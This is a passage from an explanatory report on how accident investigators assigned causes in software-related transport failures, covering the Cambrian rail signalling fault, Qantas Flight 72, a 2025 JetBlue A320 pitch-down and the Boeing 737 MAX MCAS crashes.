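RAIB traced the mistake through the project's documents. Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain wrote the program. The requirements called for the screen to show the current state of the restrictions at all times, but they did not mention separate routes. RAIB thought the Spanish team probably did not know they were needed. The project's hazard list included wrong information on the screen, but the test for that requirement did not check what would happen if a thread failed.

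The safety documents also relied on another project, a high-speed line in eastern France that was to use a similar version of GEST. Before the new signalling system on that line came into service, its designers moved the temporary restrictions into memory that survives a restart. They did this so that track maintenance staff would not have to confirm the restrictions after every restart, but the change also removed the danger. The Cambrian system still kept the restrictions in memory that did not survive a restart.

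Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent assessor for the Cambrian project, had asked for evidence of a full safety assessment of the French version and put this request in its most serious category. It withdrew the request after seeing a review by the French railway, SNCF, that predated the change to the memory. Ansaldo could still have changed the memory on the Cambrian system later, but considered this unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

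### How RAIB ranked the causes

RAIB sorted its conclusions into four ranks:

- **Immediate cause:** the signalling system went back into service after the restart without the temporary speed restrictions.
- **Causal factors:** GEST did not upload the restrictions, "probably due to a corrupted database"; signallers had no indication of the failure; the radio block centre's memory did not survive a restart; the design did not achieve the required safety level; the GEST software could not detect and manage corrupted data; and nobody found or corrected the single point of failure during design, approval and testing.
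- **Underlying factors:** Ansaldo did not appreciate that its software had a single point of failure, and Network Rail, which owns the railway and bought the system, did not carry out effective checks as the client.
- **Observations:** these included the loss of evidence and the frequent restarts.

RAIB thus classes both software design and safety assurance as causal. It classes the lost evidence as an observation, its term for a safety issue that did not cause the event but still deserves attention. This makes sense because staff lost the data only after the trains had run without restrictions. It is less obvious why RAIB also classes the frequent restarts as only an observation, since a restart wiped the restrictions.

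None of these conclusions involves a broken piece of equipment. The corrupted database comes closest, but RAIB thought a hardware fault was unlikely to have caused the corruption. RAIB also did not count the signallers or the three drivers who reported nothing among the causes. It reminded drivers to report such discrepancies, but said that the three drivers' silence should not have affected safety, because the system was supposed to control speeds without their help.

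*Investigating Software Failures*, a slide deck that uses the Cambrian case, treats people, processes and organisations as parts of a system, along with its hardware, software and data. On that view, the signallers' check was a component that worked correctly on out-of-date information. Something similar happened to the speed calculation in Washington.

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), follows up RAIB's recommendations. Hitachi had reviewed its safety processes as recommended by December 2020 (ORR, 2020). In letters to RAIB, ORR's Oliver Stewart closed the recommendation on Network Rail's role as a client (Stewart, 2023) and then those on learning from software failures and on a permanent technical fix (Stewart, 2024). The last letter came more than six years after the incident. As an earlier safeguard, staff at Machynlleth had begun to follow each automatic restart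 with a manual one and to check the upload independently against a data log.

### What the surviving evidence could prove

In Washington, the faulty equipment kept failing after the collision. Investigators found the relay still raised, indicating a vacant block, while both trains stood in it. They could change the power setting and watch the oscillation on an oscilloscope. Archived track circuit data showed which trains the circuit had missed and when the command to train 112 had changed. The modules from Rosslyn, which survived because an engineer had kept them, showed that the problem was not new. With this evidence, the NTSB could state the mechanism as established rather than probable.

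The trains provided much less evidence. Train 112 had no recorders. Train 214 had nine, but only four held data from the accident, and none of that data included information from the train control system. The NTSB had to simulate the speed of train 112 from the times it entered and left each block, and it could not determine how quickly the operator reacted.

On the Cambrian line, staff lost the most useful evidence while trying to restore the service. After several resets failed, the technician called Ansaldo's support engineer, who eventually advised deleting the information in the GEST database. Staff then re-entered the restrictions by hand and confirmed them with a test train, and normal running resumed at 15:50. They had saved a maintenance log, but not the database or the GEST server's event log, which new entries later overwrote. Neither company had told them what to keep, and in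 their experience this data had never been useful.

RAIB then had to rely heavily on the supplier, Hitachi. Little of the original design documentation could be found, so Hitachi reverse-engineered the software and built a replica of the system in France. Its engineers proposed the first tests and reported the results, and RAIB asked for further tests. When the engineers stopped the Operation thread, the replica behaved as the Cambrian system had, and they found no other failure that matched.

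They also found that the thread could stop without any human action. GEST stored each restriction twice, once by its position in kilometres and once by its distance from a marker on the track. If the identity code of one copy became corrupted, the thread could not match the pair, and it stopped with the message "unknown exception". The Cambrian technician had seen the same message during the repair work on 20 October, and the server had restarted successfully once its database was empty.

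RAIB called this strong evidence but wrote "probably" because it could not exclude another software fault, electrical interference or a power supply problem. It also could not determine whether a person, a software error or a hardware fault had corrupted the database. The surviving log showed only that the restrictions had uploaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September.

Engineers could demonstrate the single point of failure on the replica, so the finding about the design did not depend on the missing data. RAIB argued that the lessons for software design would hold even if something other than a corrupted database had stopped the thread. It also recommended a procedure for saving data after any failure on the Cambrian lines. ORR (2021) lists this recommendation as implemented.

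## Flight computers misled by bad data: Qantas Flight 72 and the A320 pitch-down of 2025

The Washington train controller relied on a single source of detection, so it had nothing to check a false reading against. An airliner's computers compare readings from several sensors for each important measurement. In 2008, the computers on Qantas Flight 72 had two good readings and still acted on a bad one. In 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down, and Airbus concluded that solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight control computer.

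### The Qantas pitch-downs

Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), it was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air at 12:40:26 local time when one of its three data units began sending wrong values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew then received repeated warnings that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast.

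At 12:42:27 the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet, and the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it dived again, less steeply, and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

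At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 people needed hospital treatment. More than 60 seated passengers were not wearing seat belts, which the ATSB listed as a contributing factor.

The ATSB ruled out turbulence and pilot inputs. Airbus simulations showed that the flight control computers had commanded the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The ATSB judged the crew's responses prompt and appropriate. Switching off the air data from the faulty unit would have prevented the first dive, but the crew had no message or procedure telling them to.

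### How the computers compared angles of attack

Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. It differs from pitch angle, which is the tilt of the aircraft's body relative to the horizon. If the angle of attack gets too large, the airflow over the wing breaks up and the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Lowering the nose corrects this. On an A330 in cruise, the angle of attack is normally 2 to 3 degrees, and the flight control computers automatically lower the nose if it gets too high.

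Three vanes near the front of the aircraft measure the angle of attack, one on the left and two close together on the right. Each vane feeds its own air data inertial reference unit, which also calculates airspeed, altitude and position. All three units send their values to each of the three primary flight control computers, which compare them 25 times a second.

For most measurements, the computers used the middle one of the three values, so one wild reading had no effect. This did not suit the angle of attack. When an aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two vanes on the right can both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore programmed the computers to average units 1 and 2, which took their readings from opposite sides, and added safeguards:

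- The computers limited how fast the average could change.
- If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored the current readings for 1.2 seconds and used the last good average, which they had stored.
- If any unit differed too much for more than one second, the computers rejected its air data for the rest of the flight. They then averaged the remaining two.

When the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers took one new average without comparing the readings or limiting the change. This worked in the usual cases. A single short spike would be over by then. If the fault lasted, the computers would already have rejected the unit after one second, so the new average would come from the two good units.

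### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

A unit that produced two short spikes could get past these safeguards. The first spike had to end within a second, so that the computers did not reject the unit, and the second had to be present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with the following values:

| Time since first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Angle used by the computers |
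|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| Within 1 second | First spike ends | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | About 26°, the new average |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | Normal | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

An angle of 26 degrees would have meant a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. Stall protection moved the elevators by 4 degrees, and a second mechanism, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6. The limit on rapid changes, meant to reduce the effect of sudden jumps, made the false value fade slowly. The command lasted about 1.8 seconds, during which the captain's sidestick had no effect.

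A larger error might have done less harm, because if the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode without stall protection and the elevators would have moved less. The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes and two periods in which the computers used the stored value.

The cockpit messages pointed to the wrong equipment. Each flight control computer has two channels that check each other. The channels read the data at slightly different moments, so during the dives they disagreed about where the elevators should be, and the computers reported faults in themselves even though they were working as designed. The data unit was malfunctioning. It had reported a fault in the part that tracks position and motion, but before the dives it reported none in the part that was sending the false angles.

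### How the flaw got into the design

Airbus introduced the flaw while fixing another. The first version of the algorithm came from the A320 and did not store old values. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system, both vanes on the right were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm and added the 1.2-second memory. Its engineers considered 1.2 seconds the longest an aircraft could safely manoeuvre on an old value, so they required a new one after that.

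In its safety assessment, Airbus considered a false angle that would cause a dive the pilots could not counteract. It concluded that this could occur only if two units failed at the same time, which it calculated would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. The data unit's manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure either. Airbus assumed that the algorithm could cope with any fault in a single unit, but the ATSB found no evidence that anyone had formally stated this assumption in the safety assessment or the specification.

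The ATSB thought a systematic check of all types of input in each mode, especially during changes between modes, would probably have revealed the problem. It acknowledged that nobody could check every part of a complex system this way, but considered it more reasonable for a small change to a safety-critical function, such as adding the memory.

### The data unit's unexplained fault

The data unit probably produced many of its spikes by putting the wrong labels on measurements. The flight control computers could then receive a correct value for some other quantity labeled as an angle of attack. The ATSB traced the mislabeling to the unit's processor module but could not find the exact mechanism.

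Investigators also never found out what triggered the fault. They considered software bugs, corrupted software, broken hardware, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including transmissions from a naval station near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have struck a chip in the unit, but there was too little evidence to tell. Testing the affected units with particles at a suitable facility was not feasible.

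The unit's memory contained no fault messages from the flight. Once the fault began, it continued until someone switched the unit off, and afterwards the unit worked normally. The same unit had behaved this way in September 2006, and a similar one did so in December 2008, both on Qantas A330s. Including Flight 72, these were the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. The ATSB suspected a slight hardware weakness in a small number of units.

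### What the ATSB called the algorithm's part

The first contributing factor the ATSB lists is "a limitation in the algorithm" that the flight control computers used for angle-of-attack data. It is the only safety issue in the report that the ATSB rated as significant. The ATSB also listed the data unit's failure as a contributing factor, but rated it as a minor issue. It therefore considered the algorithm the more pressing problem, though its ratings measure the risk to future flights, not how much each factor contributed to the accident.

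The ATSB had some grounds for using the word "limitation", though it is a mild term for software that put an aircraft into a dive. The algorithm filtered out almost all the spikes on that flight, and this was the only known dive of its kind in 28 million flight hours. European guidance allowed an event of this severity up to about once in 10 million hours. The observed rate did exceed Airbus's own stricter target of less than once in a billion hours, although a rate based on one event is very uncertain.

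In a chapter on software, the ATSB notes that when software contributes to accidents, it has usually worked as designed and the design was at fault. The A330's algorithm fits this description of a design error. The data unit's fault looks more like a component failure, perhaps with an underlying design weakness.

Some shorter accounts lose this distinction. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) attributes the dive to "a rare computer fault", which could mean either the malfunctioning data unit or the flight control computers. FlightGlobal explained more precisely that the flight control computers treated a spike after the 1.2 seconds as valid. The web page for the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) lists the occurrence category as "Control - Other", which mentions neither the algorithm nor the data unit.

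### JetBlue Flight 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced on the independent search site NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The NTSB classed the event as an incident, so a count of accidents alone would omit it.

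The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French safety board BEA, the dive probably happened during a switchover between elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which help control the aircraft's pitch and roll.

The first explanation was a broken computer. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that one of the ELACs was the cause. The airline replaced the computer, the system passed its test, and the aircraft was ready to fly again. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported the same explanation six days after the flight.

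On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". In its alert to airlines, which AeroInside quotes, Airbus identified a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of computer, the ELAC B, when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevators might move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

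European and US regulators made Airbus's instructions compulsory the same day. Under the European order, airlines had to replace or modify each affected computer before the aircraft's next flight, except for short ferry flights without passengers. The required configuration was the ELAC B with software L103+. Aviation News' *Airbus Calls for Urgent Safety Measures After Solar Radiation Risk Found* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft were affected, more than half the global fleet. Kammel and Philip (2025) called the remedy a software fix, and Michigan Public (2025) called it an upgrade, although it appears from the version number to have been a return to earlier software.

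In its preliminary account, which AeroInside dates to 29 January 2026, the NTSB reports that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor", but does not mention radiation. The NTSB sent the aircraft's ELACs to Thales in Châtellerault, France, where NTSB investigators attended the examination. Airbus and Thales are also technical advisers to the French representative in the investigation. The account gives no probable cause and describes the investigation as ongoing, so the public explanation still comes mainly from Airbus's analysis.

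### Radiation, hardware or software?

A high-energy particle that hits a chip can change a stored value. If this happened on the JetBlue flight, "radiation" would describe what changed the value and "hardware" where it changed. The software would matter after the change, because a program can check a value before using it, compare it with a copy, or limit the effect of a single wrong value.

Each label suggests a different remedy. Treating the event as a radiation problem might lead people to keep aircraft on the ground during solar storms. Treating it as a hardware problem would lead them to use chips that detect and correct errors, as later versions of the Qantas data unit did. JetBlue's original diagnosis led it to replace one computer on one aircraft. If everyone had accepted that diagnosis, thousands of other aircraft would have kept flying with L104.

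The remedy alone does not prove that the software was at fault, because engineers often use software to make up for a weakness in hardware, which is slower and more expensive to change. The choice of version is better evidence, because Airbus and the regulators accepted the same type of computer with L103+ but not with L104, and the aircraft would meet the same solar radiation with either. If they were right about L103+, the software made the difference between safe and unsafe.

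The NTSB's account does not explain the difference between L104 and L103+. L104 might have lacked a check that L103+ had, or it might have used the corrupted data in a more dangerous way. For now, the most accurate description is probably that radiation may have corrupted data in a computer whose software did not protect the aircraft from the result. A coder would probably file all of this under SCF-NP, the category for failures of aircraft systems other than the engines.

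### Bad input and bad handling

If a manufacturer argues that the corrupted data was the true cause and the algorithm merely passed it on, investigators can test this by separating bad input from bad handling. Bad input is wrong data that reaches a system. Bad handling means the system acts on wrong data even though it had the means to recognise the error or limit its effect.

The Qantas case partly supports the reply. Without the spikes, the aircraft would not have dived. The ATSB regarded the data unit as the first line of defence, because the flight control computers would have ignored the false angles if the unit had marked them as invalid. It is also true that no design can handle every possible input. If two units had sent the same false angle together, the computers would have had little basis for using the third unit's value instead.

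But on Flight 72, units 2 and 3 worked normally throughout, so the computers had the data they needed to reject the spike. They rejected nearly all the others, but accepted this one because the algorithm skipped the comparison at one moment. The ATSB also listed other checks that would have prevented the problem or reduced its effect, such as comparing the angle of attack with the aircraft's pitch. It acknowledged that this was easier to see in hindsight, and that extra checks can introduce new errors, as the 1.2-second memory had done. These are good reasons not to call the designers careless, but the algorithm was still one of the causes.

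The same kind of bad input could be harmless or dangerous, depending on its timing and on the algorithm that received it. In September 2006, the data unit later involved in Flight 72 produced spikes for about half an hour on the same aircraft, with no reported effect on its flight path. The A320 could carry the same model of data unit, but its algorithm had no 1.2-second memory, and the ATSB found that the fault would not have significantly affected it.

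Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory and added a check for readings that jump back and forth, which it could do without knowing why the data unit had failed. The ATSB was satisfied that the new algorithm dealt with the problem, even though the original fault might return. Northrop Grumman, which made the data unit, could not remove a fault it did not understand, so it improved the unit's ability to detect faults.

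The Qantas computers turned a false reading of less than a second into a 10-degree elevator command that the captain could not override while it lasted. Under the ATSB's definition, both the data spikes and the computers' algorithm were contributing factors, because the accident would probably not have happened if either had been absent.

The distinction is harder to apply to the JetBlue flight. If Airbus is right, the data became corrupted inside the flight control computer, so the computer may not have received any bad input. Investigators could still ask whether the program had any way to detect the changed value before it moved the elevators. To answer, they would need to know which value changed, how L104 used it, and whether L103+ would have caught the error.

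This test also depends on how many readings a system receives. The software at issue on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so it had no second reading to compare with a false one. This does not excuse the software, because using one sensor was part of the design.

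## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

In October 2018 and March 2019, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft because one sensor on each wrongly showed a very high angle of attack. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in farmland near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. The Indonesian board listed nine contributing factors, while the Ethiopian board named MCAS as the only probable cause, and the American and French boards objected.

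### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX from an earlier 737 and gave it engines with larger fans and redesigned casings. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's safety board, the Komite Nasional Keselamatan Transportasi (KNKT), Boeing's tests and analysis suggested that the new engines would change how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Certification rules require that the control column not become easier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall, so Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the earlier model that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

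MCAS worked through the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust its angle, or "trim" it, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. The column itself moves the elevators. MCAS followed a few rules:

- It operated only with the autopilot off, the flaps retracted and a high angle of attack.
- It took the angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had one on each side.
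- It turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed or 0.6 degrees at high speed.
- It stopped if a pilot used the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the angle still seemed too high five seconds after the pilot released them, it started again.

At low speed, a full MCAS command moved the stabiliser for a little over nine seconds. If a pilot then reversed only part of that movement, the next command started from a more nose-down position. Pulling on the column raised the nose for a while but did not stop MCAS. The crew could stop it for good only by disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches, and they then had to move the stabiliser by hand with a wheel.

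### Lion Air Flight 610

An engineer in Denpasar, Bali, installed the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft on 28 October 2018, less than a day before the crash, because the captain's speed and altitude displays had failed several times. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had miscalibrated it during refurbishment. The error was steady, so a filter for brief spikes, like the one on Qantas Flight 72, would not have removed it.

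The next flight took the aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. A stall warning started at lift-off, and later the nose kept dropping. The captain regained control by turning off the electric trim with the cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew.

In Jakarta, the captain reported that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control feel system had come on. He did not report the stall warning, the moving stabiliser or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers flushed the air-pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

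Flight 610 took off at about 06:20 the next morning, or 23:20 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The two sensors differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run onwards. As the nose wheel left the ground, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started. The two pilots' instruments also showed different speeds and altitudes.

At 23:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The stabiliser's position fell from 6.1 to 3.8 units, where a unit is one degree and a lower number means more nose-down. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds, but used electric trim only after MCAS had finished. The crew then extended the flaps again.

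The pilots retracted the flaps again at 23:25:27. KNKT's chronology lists 21 MCAS activations over the next five minutes or so, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for the unreliable airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic control. At 23:30:48 the captain asked him to take over, but did not tell him how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The stabiliser was then at about 5.4 units.

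| Time (UTC) | Nose-down command | Position after command | First officer's nose-up trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 1 second, then 4 seconds |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended | Not stated | None |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds (46 kg) of force, but the aircraft kept descending. The flight data recording stopped at 23:31:54.

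### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 the sensor failed more abruptly. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by the Ethiopian Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), states that the left sensor's reading began to go wrong at 05:38:44 UTC, just after lift-off. It soon reached 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3. The captain's stick shaker operated for almost the whole flight.

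The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, at 05:39:23. The false angle had also made the computer miscalculate the minimum safe speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to fly faster. It disconnected after about half a minute, when the aircraft began to descend. Four seconds later the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS activated.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS command | What the crew did | Stabiliser position |
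|---|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | 9 seconds nose-down | The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units, then 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | About 7 seconds nose-down | The captain trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, and the crew used the cutout switches at about 05:40:38 | 2.3 units at the end |
| 05:40:43 | A third nose-down command | The crew had already cut off the electric trim | No movement |
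| 05:43:21 | About 5 seconds nose-down | The crew pulled on the column | 2.3 to 1.0 units |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser too far nose-down. For the next two and a half minutes the pilots pulled with an average force of 94 pounds. The engines were still near take-off power, and at 05:41:21 the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Soon afterwards the first officer tried to trim by hand and told the captain that it was not working.

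At about 05:43:11 the recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which could happen only if the crew had switched it back on. The captain did not trim again. MCAS activated for the last time ten seconds after these inputs, and the recordings ended at about 05:43:44.

### The Indonesian list

KNKT named no single probable cause. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in its report. World of Aviation reproduces them. They are in chronological order, not in order of importance:

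1. **Certification:** Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond to malfunctions followed industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong.
2. **Certification:** because of these assumptions, and an incomplete review of the alerts a crew would face together, Boeing considered a single sensor acceptable for MCAS, and the design met the requirements.
3. **Design:** MCAS relied on one sensor, which made it vulnerable to a false reading.
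4. **Manuals and training:** pilots had no guidance on MCAS, which made it harder to respond.
5. **Design and maintenance:** Boeing had not correctly enabled an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, so it could not help crews or engineers find the fault.
6. **Maintenance:** a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor and not noticed.
7. **Maintenance:** KNKT could not establish that the engineer had tested the sensor properly after installing it.
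8. **Crew and maintenance:** the log for the previous flight omitted the stick shaker and the trouble with the stabiliser.
9. **Crew:** the pilots could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls, partly because the situation was difficult and partly because of weaknesses in flying, using checklists and communicating.

The missing alert was part of the separate display software. Boeing's certified design included the alert on every MAX, but the version a subcontractor produced worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in the next software update.

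The engineer in Denpasar did not record the sensor's readings during the installation test, and some of the photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft. The NTSB and Boeing later repeated the test with a sensor deliberately set 33 degrees off, and the sensor failed. KNKT concluded that the method could also have revealed an error of 21 degrees. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs, and that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults.

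KNKT noted that instructors had already recorded the first officer's difficulties with handling the aircraft and choosing checklists, and that the captain's records mentioned teamwork. It could not determine why the captain failed to mention the trim when he handed control to the first officer. He may not have realised how often he was using it, may have been too busy, or may have expected the first officer to notice.

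DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) reduces the nine factors to "mechanical and design issues" and a lack of proper pilot training. This is a fair summary for a news report, but it leaves out that the design issue was a program that acted on data from one sensor.

### The Ethiopian report and the objections to it

The EAIB gave the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", which resulted from a false angle-of-attack reading (quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*). The French board, the BEA, pointed out that all of the EAIB's contributing factors also related to MCAS. Amdeye Ayalew, who led the Ethiopian investigation, blamed Boeing for not disclosing problems with MCAS early enough, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final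 report* (2022).

The BEA had read out the flight recorders at Ethiopia's request. Its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* agrees with the EAIB about the contribution of MCAS. The BEA's objections mainly concern the 76 seconds between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS command. When the stick shaker activates, the stall recovery procedure requires the crew to lower the nose and turn off the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The captain lowered the nose but left the autothrottle on and kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA also found no sign that either pilot had noticed the messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed.

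It wanted the report to list the following as contributing factors:

- the crew's failure to carry out the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures
- the captain's insistence on the autopilot
- too little use of electric trim
- the failure to reduce thrust
- the airline's reliance on an electronic document system to tell pilots about MCAS, which did not show whether they had read or understood the information.

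The BEA also asked for the reasons behind the pilots' behaviour, including their training and the airline's organisation. The first officer had about 300 hours of flying experience according to the BEA, or 361 according to the EAIB. He seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker began. According to the BEA, the EAIB removed passages of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties.

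The NTSB also accepted that the MCAS commands belonged in the probable cause. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*, it wanted to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor control of thrust, and to list the airline's failure to prepare its crews as a contributing factor. The NTSB objected to the EAIB's criticism that crews had no documentation on MCAS, because Boeing had sent information to all MAX operators four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, which indicates that he had absorbed at least part of that advice or of his earlier training.

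The boards also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The EAIB blamed electrical problems, present since the aircraft left the factory, that had made the sensor's heater fail. The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, probably a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The BEA supports this with wind tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which found no other explanation for the readings. The BEA says the EAIB received these results in September 2019.

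A bird strike seems a better explanation than a wiring defect, although the manufacturer had an interest in clearing its own product. The difference matters for prevention because a wiring defect could affect other aircraft from the same factory. It matters less for judging MCAS, which would have received a false angle-of-attack reading either way.

Under international rules, a state that disagrees with a draft report can have its comments attached to the final version. The NTSB and the BEA, which had been discussing the draft with the EAIB since January 2021, asked it to attach theirs. The EAIB instead published its report with a link to a BEA document that was not the version the BEA had asked it to attach. The NTSB and the BEA then published their comments themselves.

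Every board in this dispute had some connection, direct or indirect, to the companies involved. The EAIB reports to Ethiopia's transport ministry, and state-owned Ethiopian Airlines was one of its technical advisers. The NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing designed and built the aircraft. The French investigators had less obvious reason to protect Boeing, since France is home to its main rival, Airbus, so their support for the criticism of the crew carries some weight.

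The shorter labels that agencies give the crashes differ even more. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* describes the Lion Air crash by its final event, the collision, while the BEA's headline for the Ethiopian crash lists sensor damage, "inappropriate" crew actions and then MCAS.

### The three-second assumption

Before the MAX entered service, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated this hazard "major", meaning it could reduce control or increase the crew's workload. Only the two higher ratings, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", required a detailed analysis of how individual faults could lead to the hazard. According to KNKT, such an analysis could have identified the single sensor as a weak point.

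The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the nose dropping, pull on the column, trim away the force and, if necessary, use a procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. Following FAA guidance, Boeing also assumed that they would respond within three seconds, during which MCAS can move the stabiliser only 0.81 degrees. In the first activation on Flight 610, MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.3 degrees before the captain trimmed.

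Whether the captain responded in time depends on what counts as a response. He pulled on the column in less than two seconds, which meets the assumption if pulling counts. But he did not use electric trim for about ten seconds, and on later activations he took more than three seconds to use it. KNKT considered the delay understandable because the crew were reacting to a heavy column and had no indication that MCAS was causing it. KNKT called Boeing's reliance on the memorised procedure "inappropriate".

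Boeing's tests had not put pilots in this situation. Its simulator trials moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but never by the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. They also left out the false sensor reading and the stick shaker and conflicting instruments that would have come with it. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but decided that these were no worse than one, reasoning that a pilot would trim back each time.

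The pilots' response was therefore part of the software's safety case, much as the signallers' check was meant to make up for the weaker server on the Cambrian line. As an invented example of how much depended on that response, suppose a sensor sends a dangerously high reading on one flight in a million. If one crew in 1,000 then fails to control MCAS, one flight in a billion crashes, but if two crews in three fail, one flight in 1.5 million does.

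Of the three crews whose flights are described here, two lost control of the aircraft, and the one flying to Jakarta landed safely. Three flights are far too few to estimate a rate, but these outcomes are hard to reconcile with the design assumption that crews would almost certainly respond correctly.

"The pilots did not trim enough" and "the software needed pilots to trim more than they did" describe the same fact. An investigator who writes only the first assumes that Boeing's expectation of pilots was reasonable, while the second leaves open whether the expectation or the pilots' performance was at fault. The two descriptions are equivalent only for the pilots' response to MCAS. The Ethiopian crew's failure to reduce thrust, for example, was a separate problem that began before MCAS activated, although the resulting high speed later made the stabiliser harder to move by hand.

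### The case for naming the software

MCAS was the common factor in the two crashes. The crews worked for different airlines, and their sensors failed in different ways. One sensor had a constant error when it left a repair shop, and the other broke or lost its heater just after take-off. In both cases the aircraft could fly, and the sensor on the other side worked.

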